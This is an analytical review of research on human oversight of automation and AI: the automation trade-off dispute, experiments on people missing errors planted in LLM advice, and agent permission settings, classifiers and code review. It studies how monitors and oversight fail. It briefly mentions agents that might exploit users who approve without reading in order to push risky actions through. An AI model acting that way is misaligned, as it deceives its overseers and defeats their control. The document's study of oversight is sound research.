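The dispute resumed in 2024, when Endsley defended the trade-off. She argued that three experiments with non-students, which Jamieson and Skraaning had cited against the trade-off, tended to support it, and that two of them were very small. One had six participants and found a trend (p = 0.16) towards slower performance with more automation when the automation was unreliable. Another had three participants in each condition and found a trend in the predicted direction (p = 0.07). The third, a study of air traffic controllers, had 20 participants and found a trend (p = 0.14) towards better performance by hand than with an unreliable aid. The 2014 ranking method leaves out such trends because it treats any difference that is not statistically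 significant as a tie.

She also repeated the criticism of the sample in the valve experiment, and added that crews who had met one stuck valve would expect another in the next session. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that crews differed a good deal in whether and when they found the remedy. Their reply addresses how hard the problem was to solve, but not whether the stuck valve surprised the crews. A crew that expects trouble with a valve is in a different position from one that has seen the system work for years.

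Endsley's statistical objection to the awareness result, that the confidence intervals of the four versions overlapped, is weak. When the same people try every version, these intervals include the stable differences between people, which the comparison between versions removes. The intervals can therefore overlap even when the versions clearly differ.

Endsley's other evidence was a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents from Gawron's review. She classed 58 per cent as involving operators who were out of the loop or unaware of the situation, 27 per cent confusion about the automation, and 36 per cent trouble directing it, with some cases in more than one group. These cases show that experienced professionals can lose track of what automation is doing, but not that the problem grows with the degree of automation, because the list has no comparable count of flights with less automation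 and no count of the failures that crews handled well.

These arguments rest on a disagreement about what kind of claim the trade-off is. Endsley reads it as a claim about probability, that more automation raises the chance of poor performance after a failure, depending on factors such as competing tasks, training and displays. On this reading, a few contrary experiments don't refute it. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that its proponents state it as a general law and bring in these conditions only when an experiment fails to support it. Their complaint has some force, because a prediction that holds on average across many workplaces can be of little use to someone designing one control room unless researchers can specify in advance where it applies.

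Jamieson and Skraaning add that some practitioners have given up on levels. A 2013 report by a US government and industry working group found that several airlines had written policies around a fixed hierarchy of levels and later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that no single scale can rank. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. These accounts concern the usefulness of the scales, and pilots may still be slower to take over when more features are on.

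### What counts as an automation failure

The argument about the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to propose a wider classification of failures, which drew fifteen commentaries in 2024. They distinguished three kinds that originate in the automation. An elementary failure is a breakdown within the automation, such as a crash of the technician's grasping software. In a systemic failure, the parts around the automation give it bad information or counteract it. For example, a camera might send a distorted picture to working label-reading software. Their aviation examples include the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which wrong sensor data triggered an automatic function. An interaction breakdown comes from a poor fit between the automation and its user, as when the software enters a mode that the screen doesn't show. They listed mistakes by people and organisations, such as inadequate training,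 separately.

Endsley disagreed with Wickens's main objection, because she thought the stuck valve was a realistic failure of automation. But she criticised the classification for mixing causes with effects and for placing too much blame on operators. For example, someone may switch off an autopilot by accident because the buttons are badly placed, which is both a human slip and a design fault. She also saw no evidence that people respond differently to different kinds of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted this last point and said they were starting experiments on it. They intended the classification mainly to get researchers to vary the failures they simulate.

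Some commentators doubted that analysis should start from "failure". Randall Mumaw argued in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that the main job of human factors is to specify how the interface shows what the automation is doing, including when it works as designed but the result is dangerous. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) proposed a complementary classification and noted that operators regard any loss of support or wrong behaviour as a failure, whatever its origin. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, and Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, extended the discussion to whole organisations of people and machines. Skraaning and Jamieson feared that a definition this broad would cover every bad outcome and leave experimenters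 with nothing definite to test.

Most of these schemes leave out the property that matters most for error detection, which is whether the operator can readily tell that something is wrong. A crash of the grasping software may trigger a buzzer or go unreported, and so may a distorted camera picture. Classifying failures by cause helps the engineer who has to repair the system, but it doesn't show whether the operator will notice them. An exception is Roberts's commentary on driving, which sorts failures by whether the driver can readily perceive them.

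The commentaries showed how narrow the existing experiments are. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated vehicles and found that only two used systemic failures and many tested similar takeover situations. Loft pointed out that most laboratory studies, including his own, spread several failures at random over one session. Participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect it, whereas pilots and military operators often know which conditions cause trouble. Results from such sessions may therefore understate how well experts perform when they know their equipment's weak spots. They may also overstate how well supervisors perform when they meet one failure a year, and pooling more sessions of the same kind would not correct either error.

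### Transparent displays

Making the automation more transparent to the operator might avoid the trade-off. A widely used model distinguishes three levels of information that the display can show: first the automation's current goals and actions, then the reasons for its recommendation, and then the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. On the technician's screen, these might be "fetching bottle 14", "label matches the order" and "92 per cent certain".

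Endsley suggested that transparency might explain why the valve experiment showed no trade-off. If the procedure software displayed its steps clearly, crews could have stayed informed even when it did most of the work. Nobody has tested this explanation, though an experiment that varied both the display and the degree of automation could. The 2014 team had looked for an effect of display quality across its 18 experiments and found none, but thought there were too few experiments to rule one out.

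Reviews of transparency experiments report better awareness and better use of automation, including recovery after a failure. In the strongest result with professional participants, which Wickens described, a side view of the traffic helped former air traffic controllers cope with a wrong recommendation. Skraaning and Jamieson, who have run transparency experiments in their nuclear simulators, nevertheless urge researchers to temper their enthusiasm and complain that people often use the word "transparency" too vaguely.

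The content of the display probably matters more than the amount. The side view helped the controllers check the aid because it gave them evidence that did not come from the aid's own reasoning. Loft notes that in many transparency experiments the advice is wrong because the automation lacks information about a change, such as a new order from a commander or a blocked road. A person who knows of the change can compare it with the reasons on the screen and see the mismatch. But if the label-reading software misreads a label, it will give "label matches the order" as its reason, its certainty may be high, and the technician will see a clear and complete explanation that is wrong.

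## Experiments on people checking AI output

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can produce a page of reasons for a wrong answer that reads as smoothly as its reasons for a right one, whereas label-reading software can give only a short reason for a wrong choice. Readers can't spot the mistake from the writing alone, so they have to know the subject or look it up. Researchers have recently tested how often people catch such errors, usually by planting them in the AI's advice.

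### What earlier experiments found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The AI may still have helped people do better than they would have alone. For example, if people are right 75 per cent of the time, the AI 88 per cent, and people with the AI 82 per cent, the AI improves people's accuracy, but using the AI alone would be more accurate. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most promising in tasks where people outperform the AI and in content creation.

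Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of them can have used chatbots like today's. Overall accuracy also combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, and researchers have to separate the two to study error detection.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), did so with 27 radiologists, who rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

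| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the 12 wrongly labelled mammograms. But both columns of the table come from readings with advice, so they don't show how many of those 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own. If the 12 were harder than the other mammograms, the table exaggerates the harm done by wrong advice.

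AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a similar result from a later study. Radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly gave a negative result. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. Many of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis in the life-support simulation had opened all the evidence without taking it in. The radiologists seem to have gone wrong at an earlier step, by not looking at the cancers for long enough.

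### Wrong advice from a chatbot

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, this group named the right diagnosis in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for those who received unaltered recommendations.

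The average of 76.1 per cent includes the three cases without planted errors. If physicians did as well on those three as the other group, they were right in about 62 per cent of the cases with errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). That would be a drop of nearly 30 percentage points, even though NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice.

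People outside medicine also follow wrong answers from chatbots. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small study in which 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT answered incorrectly 13 times, and participants agreed with nine of those answers. They were slightly more confident when they agreed with a wrong answer than when they disagreed. Participants changed their answer after asking follow-up questions in only 3 of 47 instances.

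Writing is harder to study because an edit can be bad without containing a factual mistake. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) used an editing task in which an LLM supplied planted misinformation, and identified five kinds of behaviour that could indicate overreliance. The researchers did not have enough data to predict from behaviour who would miss the errors. They also measured overreliance by the errors left in the final text, which can't show when a writer stopped checking. This measure also doesn't capture how an LLM can make texts duller and more alike.

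People can also make too little use of AI output. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without an LLM. Those with the LLM scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, an insignificant difference. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access must have ignored much good advice or failed to obtain it.

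A trial in real clinics also found no sign that physicians deferred to AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some patients talked to a chatbot before they saw a specialist, and the researchers compared physicians' notes from these consultations with notes from consultations without the chatbot. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and physicians' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But the trial planted no errors, so if the chatbot mostly reached the conclusions that physicians would have reached anyway, their notes would look the same whether they checked its output or not.

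### Showing evidence or giving a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) varied which stage of a fact-checking task people got help with. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. It produced up to 50 answers for each sentence, and its confidence was the share that gave the most common verdict.

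The researchers divided the raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people, and showed each group a different part of this output or none of it. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the checker's confidence was 62 per cent or lower. The checker was wrong about roughly 40 per cent of them. This is how often raters judged the sentences correctly:

| What raters saw | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
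|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with nothing |
| All of these plus confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with nothing |

Raters who saw search results and quotations did better when the checker was right and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict improved more when it was right but did worse when it was wrong, and overall they were not significantly more accurate than raters without help. Similarly, in the icing experiment, recommended actions did more harm than information about where the ice was.

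The quotations may have been safer partly because they were often correct. Jain and colleagues classified the checker as wrong if its final verdict was wrong, but a checker can reach a wrong verdict from good evidence. If a checker selected only quotations that supported a false claim, showing people only the evidence could mislead them too.

Another group saw two complete arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". The checker didn't mislead these raters when it was wrong, but it didn't help them when it was right either. They may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as what any other group saw.

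The benefit of evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, people without help judged 82.7 per cent of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the version with verdicts and confidence now reduced accuracy overall. A display that helps newcomers may therefore make people who have learned the task less accurate.

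Jain and colleagues also used the checker's confidence to choose which sentences to show people. On all 1,918 sentences, the checker alone was right 87.7 per cent of the time. When the checker judged the sentences it was confident about and people judged the other 280 by majority vote, accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent, or 91.3 per cent if the people saw search results and quotations. People and AI together did better than either did alone, which was not the usual result in the 2024 meta-analysis. The researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to test it, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on other sentences.

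Under this division of work, nobody reviews the checker's confident errors. By these percentages, the checker made about 236 errors, about 111 of them in the 280 sentences that people saw and the other 125 in the 1,638 sentences that nobody reviewed. With the best form of help, people and the checker together still made about 168 errors, roughly three-quarters of them in sentences that nobody reviewed.

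Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in code written by AI. The model was better at this than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

### Do explanations help people find errors?

An AI's explanation could expose a mistake by showing a step that doesn't follow, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's output in different formats. The errors in that output were ones GPT-4 had made itself, rather than ones the researchers had planted.

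| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first one listed | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.

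Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, since radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. The gain could have come from accepting more correct diagnoses, or from finding the correct diagnosis more often after rejecting a wrong one.

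GPT-4 was right more often when it produced its reasoning, which may also explain part of the gain. The advantage of the reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but it was not significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats. Each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so none of these comparisons is precise.

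The list of five diagnoses worked surprisingly badly. Radiologists followed the first diagnosis in most of the cases where it was wrong, even though doctors are trained to consider alternatives and the list should have reminded them to. Seeing a ranked list may discourage people from making their own.

An earlier experiment by Jabbour and others included a baseline without AI. Clinicians working alone judged 73.0 per cent of cases correctly, according to McKnight's Senior Living. Advice from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. Advice from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. Explanations reduced the loss by only about two points, and this difference was not significant. On these figures, unexplained advice would lower accuracy overall if it were biased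 in more than about one case in five.

A stated probability is another kind of explanation. In the fact-checking experiment, raters who saw the checker's verdict with its confidence did significantly worse than unaided raters when the checker was wrong, although the confidence on those sentences was never above 62 per cent. Showing the verdict alone did no significant harm. These results don't support Dratsch's suggestion, in RSNA's press release on the 2023 mammography experiment, that showing the probability of each output might reduce overreliance.

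A warning from a different source may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

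The traffic light gives the physician some warning of errors that would otherwise go unflagged. Like the air traffic controllers' side view, it is a separate source of evidence. However, planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to spot. LLMs learn from much of the same text, so other models may share a mistake that one makes unprompted, and the light would then be green.

### Judging before seeing the answer

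The person could also make a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as evidence that deciding first can reduce overreliance. A person who has already committed to an answer will at least notice when the AI's answer differs.

Whether noticing a disagreement helps depends on who is usually right. Suppose the technician reads each label on a blurred picture before the software displays its choice. She misreads 10 per cent of labels, the software is wrong in 1 per cent of grasps, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 grasps, she will disagree with nine of the software's ten errors, but also with about 99 of its correct choices, so only one disagreement in 12 comes from a software error. If she zooms in on the label whenever they disagree, she can catch nearly all the errors. But if she concludes from experience that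 the software is usually right and lets it proceed, reading the label first doesn't help her catch any.

The method should work better where the AI is unreliable. If the AI is wrong 40 per cent of the time and the person 30 per cent, the AI is wrong in about 61 per cent of their disagreements on a yes-or-no question. These error rates are close to those for the difficult sentences in the fact-checking experiment.

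Recent studies often ask participants for their own judgement before showing them the AI's output, but do not test whether this helps. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants estimated the probability of each of two answers before and after they consulted an LLM. Their estimates moved towards the LLM's answer, though less when it was wrong, and were no more accurate than the LLM alone. Participants who also saw LLM-generated arguments for both answers were more accurate when the LLM's own answer was wrong, but not overall. Because every participant gave an initial estimate, the experiment tested the effect of two-sided arguments but could not show whether giving an estimate first helps.

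The same problem affects a study of rare bone and joint diseases. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone and then diagnosed them again with an LLM on the same day, so any improvement could come partly from a second look. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to judge before seeing the advice and others to see it at once. They would also have to count both the wrong advice each group caught and the right advice it rejected, because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it against a better one.

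### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Laboratory experiments on returning to manual control last hours at most. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who had used AI in their ordinary work for a few months. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

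The study covers 19 experienced doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them. The measure is the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer:

| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

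Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors knew when the software was off, so this resembles a return to manual work after an announced failure. But the task still depends on noticing, because nothing alerts the doctor to a missed adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. If they are right, trials that compare AI-assisted colonoscopy with ordinary colonoscopy may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group have been using AI on other days.

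But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the software was not the only thing that changed at the clinics. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 eligible examinations in the later period, almost twice as many as before. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The drop remained after statistical adjustment for sex and for whether patients were over 60, but this can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

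Doctors also found adenomas less often with the AI software on than they had before it was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. Loss of skill could explain this decline only if it outweighed the software's help. A change in the patients would be a simpler explanation for the declines both with and without AI.

Other details also weaken the case for lost skill. The two clinics that had found the most adenomas beforehand had the largest drops, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, so it can't show whether they were hurrying. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so a drop within three months looks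 more like a change in attention than like forgetting how to recognise an adenoma.

Other research on this question is more reassuring. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and others, the study's results suggest that doctors learn from working with detection software over the long term. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with AI for one period and without it for another, in random order.

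## Overseeing AI agents: permissions, practice and law

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can edit files, run commands and send messages itself. Its errors can take effect before anyone has seen them, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no damage until somebody acts on it. Suppose the technician's label-reading software has a bug, and a programmer at her laboratory asks an agent to fix it. The agent has to find the fault in the code, correct it, test the change and install the new version. The programmer has to decide how much of this the agent may do without him.

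### Settings and levels

Common settings for agents correspond roughly to the middle of the ten-level scale, in its 2000 version.

| Setting | What happens | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest only | The agent displays a change, and the programmer makes it himself or doesn't | 4 |
| Ask before each action | The agent displays a command and runs it after he presses "yes" | 5 |
| Act unless stopped | The agent runs commands while he watches and can interrupt | 6, if he has time to object |
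| Act and report | The agent does the job and then summarises what it did | 7 |

The third setting often falls short of level 6, because an agent that runs a command every few seconds leaves no time for a veto, and interrupting it after it has deleted a file is too late. In the last setting, the agent's summary can be wrong in the same way as a screen that shows "took bottle 14" when the bottle was number 15.

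Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and every command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In its newer auto mode, a second program called a classifier allows or blocks each action. The old scale doesn't cover this arrangement because it describes one human and one computer. To the programmer it looks like level 7, but the classifier still checks each action before it happens.

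In 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published a scale that Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang designed specifically for AI agents. It describes the user's role over a whole task.

| Level and user's role | Who plans the work | What the user can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user, with help on request | Everything, since the user is in charge throughout |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
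| 3. Consultant | The agent, which asks for advice and preferences | Pause it and request changes, perhaps without being able to take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent | Approve or reject certain actions, and help when it gets stuck |
| 5. Observer | The agent | Read the logs and switch it off |

The last column is the most useful addition. Two agents could both ask for approval, but one might let the programmer correct a line of code himself while the other accepts only written requests. Both would get the same rating on the ten-level scale, although he could repair an error much faster with one than with the other.

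At level 4, the user is an "approver" who lists in advance which kinds of action need consent, and the agent has to recognise those actions. An agent that asks before every action belongs near level 1 instead. If a level 4 agent fails to recognise that a command will overwrite the laboratory's records, the user gets no prompt. Feng and his colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with users who approve without reading and agents that might exploit such users to get risky actions through.

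They also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. To assign the level, testers would let the agent attempt some tasks alone. If it fell short of a chosen success rate, a person would help a little, then more, until it reached that rate. The level would depend on the least help it needed.

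This test fits badly with the scale's main idea, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Under the same design, a more capable model would usually need less help and so get a higher level. The amount of help an agent needs to finish also doesn't indicate how many of its errors a user would notice.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) nevertheless adopts Feng's scale to sort a company's agents by risk, and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank. There are many other scales, and their labels conflict. For example, the consultant is the human on Feng's scale, but on a scale included in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, the consultant is an AI that does only what a human asks for.

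### What users approve

The best public data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, which sells an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

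Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop checking each step and start watching the work as a whole, stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the company also mentions other explanations. The product asked for approval by default, so some users may have needed time to change the setting. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. Those who reached 750 sessions within a few months of signing up may also have been unusual from the start.

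Users interrupt agents for reasons besides catching errors. About 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other interruptions came from users who had all the help they needed or had changed their minds. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they step in with context or corrections in about 3 per cent of turns. The study did not count errors in the other turns, so these interventions could address nearly all of the agents' errors or only a small fraction.

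On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. As with announced failures, the user learns from these questions that the agent needs something. They don't help when the agent has misunderstood the task and carries on without asking.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of approval prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but the percentage alone isn't enough to establish that. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, catching every dangerous command instead of none would lower a user's approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

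The same article reports an experiment that did measure missed errors. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected the command, whereas the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent).

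| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The article gives counts for the two cases where the person and the classifier disagreed, and the other counts can be found by subtraction. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Repetition may have reduced their attention. The drop could also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, if people who click quickly see more prompts in a session.

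Real users may not do this badly. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and signal detection theory predicts that people demand stronger evidence before objecting when a miss does them little harm. Anthropic also ran the comparison on its own product and used it to justify a change that makes the product more convenient. The article gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, and a classifier that also blocked most safe commands would be useless. Still, the testers' hit rate was only 13.6 per cent for commands chosen to look dangerous, which gives little reason to expect users to catch subtle ones.

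A comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that exempted some commands. A developer's official level of automation may therefore be a poor guide to how closely he supervises the agent.

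People paid more attention to plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presented for approval. A user who rejected a plan may only have changed their mind, but they must at least have noticed that they were making a choice.

### Code review under pressure

Programmers have a second chance to catch an agent's errors, because they normally submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before it is merged into the shared code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer, with the help of AI.

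After ten months, each active developer at the company was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
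| An automated review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of pull requests without human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total number tripled, so the company was accepting or rejecting roughly nine times as many unreviewed pull requests as before. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, and approved twice as many as before without comment.

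This hardly showed in the company's usual indicators. Developers merged 85 per cent of pull requests, down from 91 per cent, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and his colleagues take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the indicators miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

The rate of reversals can stay constant even when review gets worse. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 50 defects. Careful reviewers catch 30, and people later notice a quarter of the remaining 20, which leads to five reversals. Hurried reviewers catch only ten, leaving 40. If people still notice a quarter of those, reversals double to ten, so the rate does reflect the worse review. But if developers know the code less well because an agent wrote it, they may notice only an eighth, which again leads to five reversals.

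The steady rate is thus weak evidence that quality held up, because it is consistent with both this bad outcome and a good one in which the agent's changes contained fewer defects to begin with. A company could find out which occurred by planting known defects in pull requests and counting how many its reviewers catch.

Data from other organisations suggest the pattern isn't unique to this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests written without detectable AI help. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests written with it. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46 per cent for the others, so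 AI authorship doesn't explain the whole decline.

In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that contributors closed most AI-assisted pull requests without any explicit review. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined attracted more comments on average than human ones, though developers merged those from all five faster. He and colleagues also found about 9 per cent more comments on AI-written changes when they compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Reviewers seem willing to examine agents' work, but they have too much of it.

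### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Apart from outright bans, its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, or built into certain regulated products. Classification depends on use, so an agent that sorts job applications could fall under these duties, while one that fixes label-reading software in a laboratory normally would not.

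*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware that they may trust the output too readily, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

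Article 14 doesn't require a human to approve every action. Its most specific rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. If each independently misses half of the false matches, only a quarter will pass both, but the second person adds very little when the same resemblance misleads both.

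These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it is the only one the Act names. They see several weaknesses in the provision. The provider, who designs the system, must enable awareness of the bias, but many of its causes, such as workload and incentives, lie with the organisation that uses the system. A violation would also be difficult to prove, because a court would need to know what an unbiased person would have decided. They suggest that the technical standards that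 spell out the Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

Making people aware of automation bias is also a modest aim. In the life-support simulation, warning students that the aid might fail protected them from the first unreported fault far less than experiencing failures in training did. A provider might satisfy the wording by adding a paragraph about automation bias to its manual, without changing what anyone notices.

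### Does a human overseer make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which research suggests they can't. He argues that this assumption makes matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms. For example, a welfare office that wants to use software that wrongly flags many honest claimants may win approval by promising that an official will review every case. If the official accepts nearly every flag, the errors still reach the claimants, and the office can blame the official.

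Green would move the main check to before adoption, when an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all. The agency could no longer rely on an official's signature to excuse a bad system.

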